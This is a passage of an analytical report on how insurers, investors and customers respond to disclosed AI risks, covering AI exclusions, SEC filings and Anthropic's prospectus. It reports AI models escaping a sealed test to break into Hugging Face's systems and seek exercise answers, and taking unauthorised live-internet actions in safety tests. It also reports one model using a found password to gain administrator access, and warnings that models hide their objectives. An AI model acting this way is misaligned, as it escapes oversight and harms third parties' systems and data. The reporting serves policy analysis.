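The knowledge that business-interruption insurers needed was available. Public health agencies had warned about pandemics for years, and life insurers had models of them. But a model of how many people will die can't be used to predict how many restaurants a government will close, and the people who priced restaurant policies had apparently not asked about closures. Publishing more about viruses would have done little for them unless someone also worked out how a pandemic would affect restaurants.

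Trout concludes from these cases that insurers do well with "known unknowns", risks they recognise but can't measure precisely, such as reactor damage or extra deaths in an epidemic. In Trout's view, they fail badly with "unknown unknowns", risks they never considered, such as the scale of the September 11 attacks. Trout adds in their defence that governments, markets and other businesses missed the same risks.

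The distinction is sensible but much easier to apply in hindsight. Terrorism at the World Trade Center was hardly unimagined, since bombers had attacked it in 1993, yet insurers still charged nothing for the risk. Trout's successes also come from risks that insurers had agreed to cover, usually with strict limits on the largest losses. Insurers have often responded to a newly recognised risk by refusing to cover it, as many did with terrorism after 2001, and loss ratios don't include those refusals.

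Disclosure could help insurers by alerting them to AI risks they had not considered. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face reported that an intruder had spent about four days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models, which had escaped from a sealed test and searched for the answers to a hacking exercise. An underwriter who had overlooked this risk would now know to ask AI developers whether their models might break into another company's systems against the developers' intentions.

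But knowing about a risk does not mean that insurers will cover it. On July 10, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. At least one part of the industry therefore already knew that agents could cause trouble.

### AI exclusions

Most business insurance written before about 2025 covered AI losses by accident. If a shop's chatbot defamed a customer, the shop's general liability policy (the standard cover for claims that a business harmed others) would probably pay, because it didn't exclude such claims. Insurers call this "silent AI", after the earlier term "silent cyber". CSIS cites an estimate from AIUC's July plan that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, whose premiums include no charge for it.

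In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional forms that an insurer can attach to a policy to remove generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of them:

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
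| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for a company's products and finished work |

These forms could apply broadly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that the first one applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. If a furniture maker used a chatbot to draft assembly instructions and a badly assembled bookcase fell on someone, the furniture maker's insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI. The furniture maker would reply that it arose from the bookcase. Lyons expects a new generation of lawsuits over such questions.

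The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover if the person suing it claimed that AI was involved, even if no AI was used.

Regulators have mostly approved these requests. CSIS, citing an April 2026 report in The Information, says state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of large insurers' applications to exclude AI. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that applied during the year. The approval rate does not measure how many policies now exclude AI, because insurers can get permission without using it. AIG, for example, has permission but says it has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed, expects many insurers to use theirs soon.

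CSIS's word "retreat" therefore somewhat overstates what has happened so far. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies still didn't address AI and that the market was split. Many insurers have secured the option to withdraw from AI risk. A customer whose policy doesn't mention AI may find out what it covers only when a claim arises.

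### What AI policies cover

A few insurers and specialist firms now sell policies that name AI explicitly. Their terms, as CSIS and Leung and colleagues describe them, differ a good deal:

| Seller | When it pays | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | An AI system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer agree the target beforehand |
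| Armilla | A model underperforms, invents facts or breaks regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | An AI agent fails and causes a loss | Up to $50 million per customer, linked to an audit against its own standard |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Someone sues a company over its use of generative AI | Claim must arrive while the policy is in force |
| AXA XL (since October 2024) | Poisoned training data, misuse of others' material or breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative model, so ordinary ChatGPT users don't qualify |
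| Coalition (since December 2025) | Criminals impersonate people at a company with fake video or audio | Pays for the response, while stolen money may depend on a separate crime policy |

Some established insurers are also adding AI cover to their normal policies. The specialist insurer CFC added it to seven products in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask customers set questions about how they govern AI. For these products, information already affects whether a customer gets cover. Munich Re, for instance, has insured a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. In each example, the customer gives information to its own insurer rather than in a public report.

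Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market using public material available up to May 2026. They listed 55 threats from AI, such as invented answers and stolen training data, and 26 insurance products or exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged whether the insurer claimed to cover the threat, excluded it, or left the matter unclear. Insurers had taken some visible position in 461 of them. They claimed to cover the threat in 243 of these (53%), left it unclear in 127 (28%) and excluded it in 91 (20%).

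The researchers call the slight majority of "yes" answers an upper bound. They counted a threat as covered if the seller's marketing named it, and the contract may cover much less. The result also depends on the list of products, which includes 14 that were designed or extended for AI and would be expected to claim to cover it.

A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, gives nearly the opposite impression. It shows how the eight main types of corporate insurance treat 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available in 13, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. The two tables differ because the Geneva Association looked at the standard policies that most businesses hold, while Leung and colleagues also included new specialist policies. A company can probably buy cover for a chatbot that invents facts, but increasingly it will have to buy that cover separately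 and accept a limit of $25 million or $50 million.

### What frontier developers have bought

Those limits would be trivial for a frontier developer, though generous for a dentist's office. The firmest figure for a developer's own cover comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in October 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. The figure is now more than a year old, and OpenAI did not publish it.

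The report gave the policy's limit but not its premium, so it can't confirm Trout's estimate that catastrophic cover would cost 6 to 10% of the limit each year. It also didn't specify which harms the policy covers. A $300 million policy for copyright claims and faulty advice would be very different from one that paid out after a biological attack.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't pay the whole sum. In its prospectus, Anthropic discloses that insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits is becoming more expensive. It also warns that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

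Larger companies have less need for outside insurers. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives, or in-house insurers, for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives too. Insuring through a captive doesn't put an independent price on the danger of a company's models.

Kevin Kalinich, who works on such risks at Aon, has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity, meaning money they are willing to put at risk, for companies that provide frontier models. A single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in established lines such as property insurance, but a frontier developer appears able to buy only a few hundred million, even though it may be able to do more damage than a factory fire.

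For now, insurance puts very little pressure on the companies whose conduct matters most. Even if OpenAI's insurers understood its safeguards perfectly and adjusted its premium every week, the premium would reflect only the first $300 million of harm. If a cyberattack caused $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay at most 3% of it.

### Missing data, unclear law or correlated loss

Insurers and their critics give three main reasons for this caution. Insurers lack data about AI losses, nobody knows how courts will assign liability, and a single faulty model could hurt thousands of customers at once. Disclosure can do much more about missing data than about the other two problems.

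Insurers have little data for pricing AI risk. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025, it warned that most of their answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little information about how customers used AI. The few known losses also vary widely. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a fake video of its executives, so averaging the two losses would not help an insurer price either risk.

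Existing records also contain little information about the customers that insurers most want to understand. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that merely use AI barely appear in it. They may have had few losses, or they may have kept them quiet, as hacked companies used to. An insurer would set very different premiums in those two cases.

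In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer can calculate a failure rate from those two numbers, which most published incident reports don't provide. But the rate applies to safety tests, and a model that books hotel rooms might misbehave far less often.

The law is unsettled too, and cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS. When Hugging Face was broken into, it had no contract with OpenAI that said who would pay, and its own insurance might not have helped either, depending on how the policy defined a "user". After the incident, a review with contributions from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check that definition in their own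 policies, because a rogue AI agent may fall outside it if it includes only employees and contractors.

Munich Re's aiSure policy pays whenever an AI system misses an agreed target, so nobody has to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer can also test the system against that target before setting a price.

The map by Leung and colleagues allows a rough test of the three explanations. Intellectual property infringement is one of the two threats that the most products claim to cover, with nine each, even though courts are still deciding basic questions and the settlements have been enormous. This suggests that unsettled law alone does not keep insurers away. Thin data alone does not seem to either, since eight products claim to cover invented answers, where data is scarce. Insurers seem willing to take on both problems as long as the limits are small.

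Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers correlated loss, meaning the combined losses of customers across many insurers when a widely used model fails. A company might still argue that an existing policy covers its own share. Kalinich says an insurer might survive a very large loss at one customer, but can't easily price a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

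This is only one threat out of 55, and the coding relied on marketing material. Still, it fits the other evidence, including AIUC's advice to exclude failures of the underlying model. Correlated loss seems to best explain why insurers offer only low limits and why frontier developers, whose models would be the source of such a failure, can buy so little coverage.

It explains the broadest exclusions less well. Berkley's wording would exclude even a loss from one chatbot's wrong answer, which would not threaten an insurer's solvency. Missing data, unclear law and a commercial motive explain these exclusions better. Insurers removed cyber losses from general policies in the 2000s and 2010s and then sold cyber insurance separately. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, says they are following "that same playbook" now.

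More incident data could shorten this process for ordinary AI errors, as breach notices did for cyber insurance. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow from a niche product into a standard one, and a legal duty to report AI losses might help AI cover grow faster. Disclosure could also show insurers which customers depend on the same model, so that they could cap their total exposure to it. But an insurer that finds that 8,000 of its 10,000 customers use one model should sell less cover, and those customers have only a few other frontier models to switch to.

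## How investors price what developers disclose

When a developer causes more harm than its insurance covers, its shareholders lose money next. OpenAI's insurers reportedly have $300 million at stake. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its shareholders held stock worth $1.5 trillion, 5,000 times as much. On that basis, investors have far more reason than insurers to study what a developer discloses.

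A share is worth whatever investors expect to receive from it, marked down for waiting and for risk. If a company's payouts grow steadily, a common formula is:

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the yearly gain investors demand for holding a company's shares. It is also the company's cost of capital, because the company has to offer that much to raise money.

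A developer that will pay out $36 billion next year, with payouts growing by 5% a year, is worth $900 billion to investors who require a 9% return. Suppose investors then learn that it has a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would leave its shares worthless. They will require a return about 0.1 percentage points higher in years without a disaster, and the company's value will fall by 2.4%, to $878 billion.

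A lower share price costs a company money when it sells shares. Anthropic's offering raised about $81 billion, so a price 2.4% lower would have cost it about $2 billion. The shares its staff and executives own would also have been worth less. A developer that cut its yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would add about $21 billion to its value if investors could tell the difference, but they can't if all they have is a report that calls the risk "very low".

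### What companies have to file

A company that offers shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus. After that it files annual reports (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q). It also files a notice (Form 8-K) within four business days of certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a major contract. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these rules.

Much of what goes into the filings depends on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that might happen, the Supreme Court told judges in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh the probability against the magnitude. This test resembles an insurer's calculation of expected loss, but it counts only what matters to investors. A cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage would just about reach the threshold for a catastrophe in the state AI laws.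 Even if Anthropic had to pay for all of it, the bill would be less than 0.1% of the company's value. Its lawyers could reasonably argue that the sum was immaterial, though they might lose, because courts also consider things like damage to a company's reputation.

Private companies file none of these reports, though the SEC's rules against fraud still apply to them. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI developers grew so large without having to file. Until 2012, a company with more than 500 shareholders of record generally had to start reporting, which helped push Google and Facebook onto the stock market. The JOBS Act raised the threshold to 2,000 (or 500 who don't qualify as wealthy or expert investors) and stopped counting employees paid in shares. Hundreds of people can also invest through one special-purpose company and count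 as a single shareholder. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

Listed companies have told investors little about AI risk between annual reports. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 8-K filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Using a language model, they classified about two-thirds of the filings with readable text as positive in tone. Most announced contracts, partnerships or financial results, and few mentioned safety. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google each made between 9 and 14 of the filings, perhaps because a deal that would transform a small company is immaterial to companies of their size.

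The count doesn't show that companies were hiding bad news, because they have to report large contracts, which are usually good news, and no item on the form is specifically for AI failures. It is more telling that companies most often used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere.

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to do for AI what it did for cybersecurity in 2023. Since then, a company has had to file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, and to describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk. They propose:

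- official guidance on which AI incidents are material, such as a major outage or a failure that forces a company to compensate many customers
- a new 8-K item for those incidents
- a yearly section on how the company uses, tests and oversees AI, and which suppliers it depends on
- prosecution of companies that make false claims about AI
- a rule that would make a private company start reporting once it had raised, say, $1 billion or had 250 shareholders

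They think the cyber rule has worked, because companies now report incidents faster and in a more comparable form. There were some problems early on. In 2024 an SEC official asked companies to stop using the rule's new disclosure item for incidents they had not found to be material.

A separate item for AI would fill a gap in the cyber rule, which covers only attacks on the reporting company's own systems. When a developer's model breaks into someone else's network, the victim may have to file a notice, but the developer may not have to. The proposed item might still miss such a case, because it would cover only incidents that meaningfully affect the developer's own business. If a model escaped and was caught before it cost anybody much money, the developer would probably not have to report it, although investors could learn a great deal from the incident.

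### Why lawyers like long warnings

If a company's prospectus contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law required, buyers can sue and the company must compensate them, even if the mistake was innocent. It can owe them at most the price they paid, which for Anthropic is about $81 billion. Later filings carry less risk because investors have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that silence does not break the main antifraud rule unless it makes another statement misleading.

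These rules affect how companies write about danger. Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator’s ‘Judgment Day’?*, notes that the "risk factors" section of a filing exists to describe what makes the investment risky and to protect the company against lawsuits. A warning protects the company whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, so the company's lawyers have good reason to mention a risk and little reason to say how large it is. Frankness about a danger mostly helps a developer in a prospectus, as long as it gives no numbers, though it can hurt the developer in a negligence case.

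Companies get into legal trouble when they describe a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Google fixed the flaw but did not disclose it, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court in California let shareholders sue, and Alphabet settled with them for $350 million in 2024, after settling with the users for $7.5 million.

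The case gives developers a good reason to report incidents that have already occurred. The two settlements also show that securities law protects shareholders, who received almost 50 times as much as users because they had lost more money, not because they had suffered a greater wrong.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026. The public first saw Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, less than four weeks before trading began. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the risk factors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that they total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

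Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says some people inside the company share this concern. It expects its models could act harmfully on a large scale without anyone directing them. The models do a growing part of the company's research, including its safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the company may become worse at measuring their alignment.

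Anthropic says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. An investor can infer that losses beyond the policy limits would fall on Anthropic's shareholders until their shares are worthless, and then on the victims.

Anthropic's prospectus gives specific financial figures, including $16.2 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 and about $750 billion of commitments to buy computing power. It is also fairly specific about the break-ins during the company's cybersecurity tests. Four models got into outside systems, and one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

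By contrast, the passages that Nolan and Mills quote attach no probability to the catastrophe itself, describing it only as something that "could" or "may" happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more specific, publicly putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An analyst could not simply put that figure into the share-price formula, because it covers the whole industry and probably rests on judgment rather than calculation.

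Readers disagree about whether the warnings are bold or timid. Mills calls them the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since most of the 69,800 words concern ordinary matters such as competition and supplier contracts.

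Other companies' warnings are milder. Ervine searched the SEC's database early in 2026 and found companies saying that their AI might affect human rights, privacy or jobs and so harm their reputations. Alphabet has used much the same wording in its annual reports.

The prospectus also gives investors reasons to regard safety as an expense. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic says it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that it could lose customers and its competitive position by doing so. In Mowshowitz's reading, the central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic says it will fall behind its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor who believed all of this might well value the shares lower because of Anthropic's caution.

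### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises the prospectus for treating job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe only as risks to Anthropic. The prospectus even lists the company's public statements about danger as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to publish a separate Public Risk Statement on the risks its products pose to other people.

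This describes the prospectus accurately, but a prospectus is supposed to be about the investment. The state laws already require developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk for everyone else. Chakravorti's proposal would add less dramatic harms, such as workers losing skills because they rely on AI. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks to show what is missing. Some of his examples have little to do with Anthropic, though, and a statement from the company could hardly account for them. One is a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, and another is Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI.

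Chakravorti's better argument concerns Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it materially affects, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served them. He says these reports have described Anthropic's efforts but not their results. People outside the company can't do much about that, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a substantial holding to sue to enforce the balancing duty.

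### What buyers and analysts made of it

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company priced them at $83, above its expected range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly reached $114.99 and closed at just over $97, on a day when US share indexes fell to seven-month lows.

In September 2026, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reported that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He said they weren't looking at whether a company might end civilisation, and that the question didn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought such fears might even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

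Analysts' reports deal with familiar business risks. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on its dependence on a few suppliers of computing power and called this "the priced risk". Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* discusses cheap rival models from Nvidia and local opposition to data centres. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that public investors may struggle to gauge the larger dangers at all.

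Investors could have paid this high price and still deducted something for the risk. If they had valued Anthropic at $1.54 trillion without the danger and taken off 2.4% for it, the result would also have been about $1.5 trillion. Nobody can recover the deduction from the final figure, especially when the shares moved by far more than 2.4% within hours. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quotes a comment that the swings were unsurprising because opinions about the company's future profits differ so wildly.

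### What share prices have reacted to

Researchers can learn more from a change in price than from the price itself. In an event study, they compare how a company's shares moved around an announcement with the move they would expect given the wider market. Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins before its shares traded, so there was no share price to study.

For the large companies that own other frontier developers, a single incident may have too small an effect on the share price to detect. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares move by 1.5% on an ordinary day, it gains or loses $45 billion without any news. A safety failure that added $5 billion to its expected legal bills should lower its share price by less than 0.2%. An event study of that day could easily find no effect, even if investors had priced the bills perfectly.

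Older industries offer clearer cases. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (1994), by Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten, found that other chemical companies' shares fell after the leak, but fell less at companies that had written more about environmental matters in their financial reports before the leak.

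Investors seem to have treated companies differently according to what they had published, which is encouraging for advocates of disclosure. But Blacconiere and Patten think investors were pricing the cost of future regulation, and took the disclosures as a sign that a company was prepared for it. They do not claim that investors had estimated the chance of another Bhopal. Investors might therefore have rewarded a company that wrote well about safety as much as one that was safe.

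Mark Malek, an investment chief interviewed by Axios, considers the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 the realistic comparison for AI. CrowdStrike's shares fell by more than a third in about two weeks, erasing roughly $30 billion of value. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's shareholders therefore temporarily lost several times as much as those customers. The shareholders feared that customers would leave, and the shares recovered when most of them stayed.

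Investors can punish a failure severely when it hurts paying customers. Even a disappointing quarter can lower a company's value. Mowshowitz reports that traders in prediction markets cut Anthropic's expected value by about 4% when it announced its third-quarter revenue, which had grown 45% in three months. That cut is larger than the 2.4% a well-informed market should deduct for the 0.1% yearly chance of ruin in the earlier example.

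When an AI developer's shares fall after bad safety news, investors may be expecting lawsuits, new rules, lost customers or a real disaster. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Axios that some of his peers also worry that talk of doom will lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs. One way to separate these fears is to look at share prices on days when only the law changes. If Congress barred lawsuits over AI disasters, a disaster would be at least as likely as before, so a 1% jump in developers' shares would be a rough measure of the damages investors had been expecting.

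### The most a shareholder can lose

Even investors who knew everything would price only part of the danger, because shareholders have limited liability. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but no court can make them pay more.

The developer discussed above is worth about $900 billion. If the disaster would do $5 trillion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. Shareholders can lose at most $900 billion, so their expected loss is $0.9 billion a year. Even a perfectly informed share price would therefore reflect only 18% of the expected harm.

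It may carry less, depending on what courts would do:

| If the disaster happens | Shareholders' expected yearly loss | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Courts award all $5 trillion | $0.9 billion | 18% |
| Courts award half, $2.5 trillion | $0.9 billion | 18% |
| Courts award $500 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| Victims have an even chance of winning $5 trillion | $0.45 billion | 9% |
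| The law bars every claim | None, apart from lost business | Close to 0% |

Halving the award makes no difference here, because either sum would bankrupt the company. Legal reforms that raise damages in the worst cases would therefore not affect the share price, but a reform that made victims more likely to win would lower it.

Like any judgment-proof company, the developer would turn down some safeguards worth having. One that cost $2 billion a year and halved the chance of disaster would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save shareholders only $0.45 billion. Other safeguards limit the damage without changing the chance of disaster, such as a system that shuts down a runaway model within an hour. If such a system cut the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion, it would be worth $3 billion a year to the public but nothing to shareholders, because a $2 trillion judgment would still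 ruin them.

A more valuable company bears a larger share of the harm, which would be 30% at Anthropic's offering value of $1.5 trillion. But if the company became more valuable because its models had become more capable, the possible harm could grow too.

### Investors who own a piece of everything

One reply is that few investors hold shares in only one company. Pension funds and index funds, which economists call universal owners, hold shares in thousands, so a disaster that ruined banks, airlines and shops would cost them far more than their stake in the developer.

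On paper, investors bear much more of the harm if they own shares in every listed company. Suppose that $2 trillion of the $5 trillion of harm falls on other listed companies and the rest on households, governments and private businesses. The developer goes bankrupt, and its $900 billion goes to the victims in proportion to their losses, so the listed companies recover $360 billion. Investors who owned every listed company would lose $900 billion on the developer and $1.64 trillion on the others. That totals $2.54 trillion, or 51% of the harm, compared with 18% for investors who owned only the developer. If the law barred every claim, the diversified investors would still lose the $2 trillion that fell on the other companies, while those who owned only the developer might lose very little.

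The assumption that listed companies bear two-fifths of the harm may be too high, especially for a disaster that kills people. In 2020 COVID-19 killed about 350,000 Americans, yet the S&P 500 index of large companies ended the year 16% higher than it began. Government support and low interest rates caused much of that rise, but the companies' shareholders still did not bear the harm in proportion.

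Universal ownership would also have little effect on the developer's share price. An index fund would like the developer to be more careful, but selling the developer's shares wouldn't make the fund's bank shares any safer, and the developer's shares pay the fund the same as they pay anyone else. The fund might want a higher return on an asset that becomes worthless just as its other holdings fall, but the extra return would be tiny, because a loss of $2.54 trillion is less than 3% of the value of the world's listed shares, which is well over $100 trillion.

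Universal owners therefore have to use their votes and their influence, and there is some evidence that they can. José Azar and colleagues found in *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (2021) that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned larger stakes later cut their emissions more. But fund managers could ask those companies about public climate targets and tonnes of emissions. A similar request to an AI developer would need a measure of risk that nobody has yet. The same funds also own shares in the chip makers, cloud companies and software firms that profit when AI advances quickly, so they may not want a developer to slow down.

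Anthropic's shareholders couldn't insist that the company spend more on safety. Under the structure set out in the prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Founders also control a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic's arrangement could protect a cautious management from impatient shareholders, which is part of its stated purpose, but it would also protect a reckless management from shareholders who had read the 94 pages of risk factors and wanted more safety spending.

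## How customers use safety information

Anthropic's shareholders can't make the company spend more on safety, but its customers can take their business elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that they can do so at any time, while Anthropic would still owe billions of dollars for computing power. Losing customers would therefore hurt the company financially. Whether the risk of losing customers makes a developer safer depends on which dangers those customers care about.

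### From the safety report to the contract

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI agent to handle repeat prescriptions. Developer A would charge $1.8 million a year and developer B $2 million.

The pharmacy's security team begins with the safety reports both developers have published. It looks up how often each model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, because such an attack could expose patients' records. It skips the chapters on biological weapons, which don't help it choose between the two agents.

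The purchasing department then sends each developer a questionnaire about how long the developer keeps customers' data, whether it trains models on that data, and how soon it would report a breach. A certificate can replace some of these questions. Many software suppliers already pay an accounting firm to examine their security controls and write a SOC 2 report, and AIUC-1 is an attempt at something similar for agents. The pharmacy can also try both agents on old requests with the names removed.

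The team concludes that a leak of patients' records would cost the pharmacy $20 million, and that the yearly chance of one is 2% with A and 0.5% with B. The expected yearly loss is therefore $400,000 with A and $100,000 with B. B is worth up to $300,000 a year more than A and costs $200,000 more, so the pharmacy should choose B. Without the safety information, it would have bought A, the cheaper and riskier agent.

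A can win the sale back by offering better contract terms. It could give a warranty, a promise that the product will meet a stated standard, such as deleting every prescription within 30 days. Or it could offer an indemnity and cover the pharmacy's losses from a particular cause. If A promises to pay the first $10 million of losses from any leak, the pharmacy's expected loss with A falls to $200,000. Adding the price to the expected loss, A now costs the pharmacy $2 million a year, compared with $2.1 million for B.

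The indemnity has moved half of the risk to A without preventing any leaks, and it has led the pharmacy to pick the agent that leaks more often. But A would now save $150,000 a year in expected payments by cutting the chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%, so it has reason to make the repair if that costs $100,000.

The pharmacy can reduce the risk too, for instance by letting the agent see one prescription at a time instead of a patient's whole record. A full indemnity would create moral hazard, so developers attach conditions to their promises.

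Contracts also move risk towards the customer. ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic* records that Anthropic's standard commercial terms require customers to indemnify Anthropic as well. In its terms for schools, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for features that other companies supply through its service. A school that turns on such a feature must rely on the company that supplied it if something goes wrong.

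### Accidents that hurt buyers and accidents that hurt strangers

Trout separates product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. These are Trout's examples for frontier AI:

| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice and suffers minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
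| Rare, with losses above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a company's core software, and systems shut down widely | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

People pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. In the simplest economic models, which assume that buyers know how dangerous the product is, this can be enough to make the seller take the right amount of care, with little or no help from lawsuits. In the more realistic models that Trout reviews, sellers take less care when buyers know less about the danger. A good reputation can partly make up for missing information, but less well when competition is intense. Disclosure to customers should therefore help most with product accidents, where buyers already want safety and mainly lack a way to recognise it.

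Better information may change almost nothing for non-product accidents. Suppose A's model also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, spread evenly over 10 million households and businesses, and B's model has half that chance. B's extra safety is worth $5 million a year in total. The pharmacy's share of the harm would be $1,000, so B's extra safety is worth 50 cents a year to it. Even if the pharmacy understood the danger perfectly, it would have no commercial reason to pay more than that for it.

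The two kinds of accident are less distinct than the table suggests. The pharmacy's patients never signed a contract with the developer, but they can sue the pharmacy or move to another one, so the pharmacy will ask the developer to protect them. Demand from a developer's customers can therefore also protect the people those customers serve. It does little for someone a criminal attacks using the same model, because that person has no dealings with the pharmacy.

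Some safeguards protect both customers and strangers. A model that ignores hidden instructions is less likely to leak a patient's record or attack a stranger's computer on an intruder's orders. Other safeguards protect strangers but make the product worse for customers. A bioweapon filter may block a drug company's legitimate research. A developer that stores conversations can search them for signs of misuse, but a law firm would rather have its conversations deleted. Customers who press for better privacy may therefore weaken monitoring.

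### Copyright and uncapped indemnities

Copyright is an exception, because customers demanded protection even though the victim is a stranger. Starting in 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. Customers wanted this because a copyright owner can sue them, as well as the developer, if they publish copied text. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, nobody could sue a pharmacy for using the same model, so the pharmacy has no reason to ask for a similar promise about weapons.

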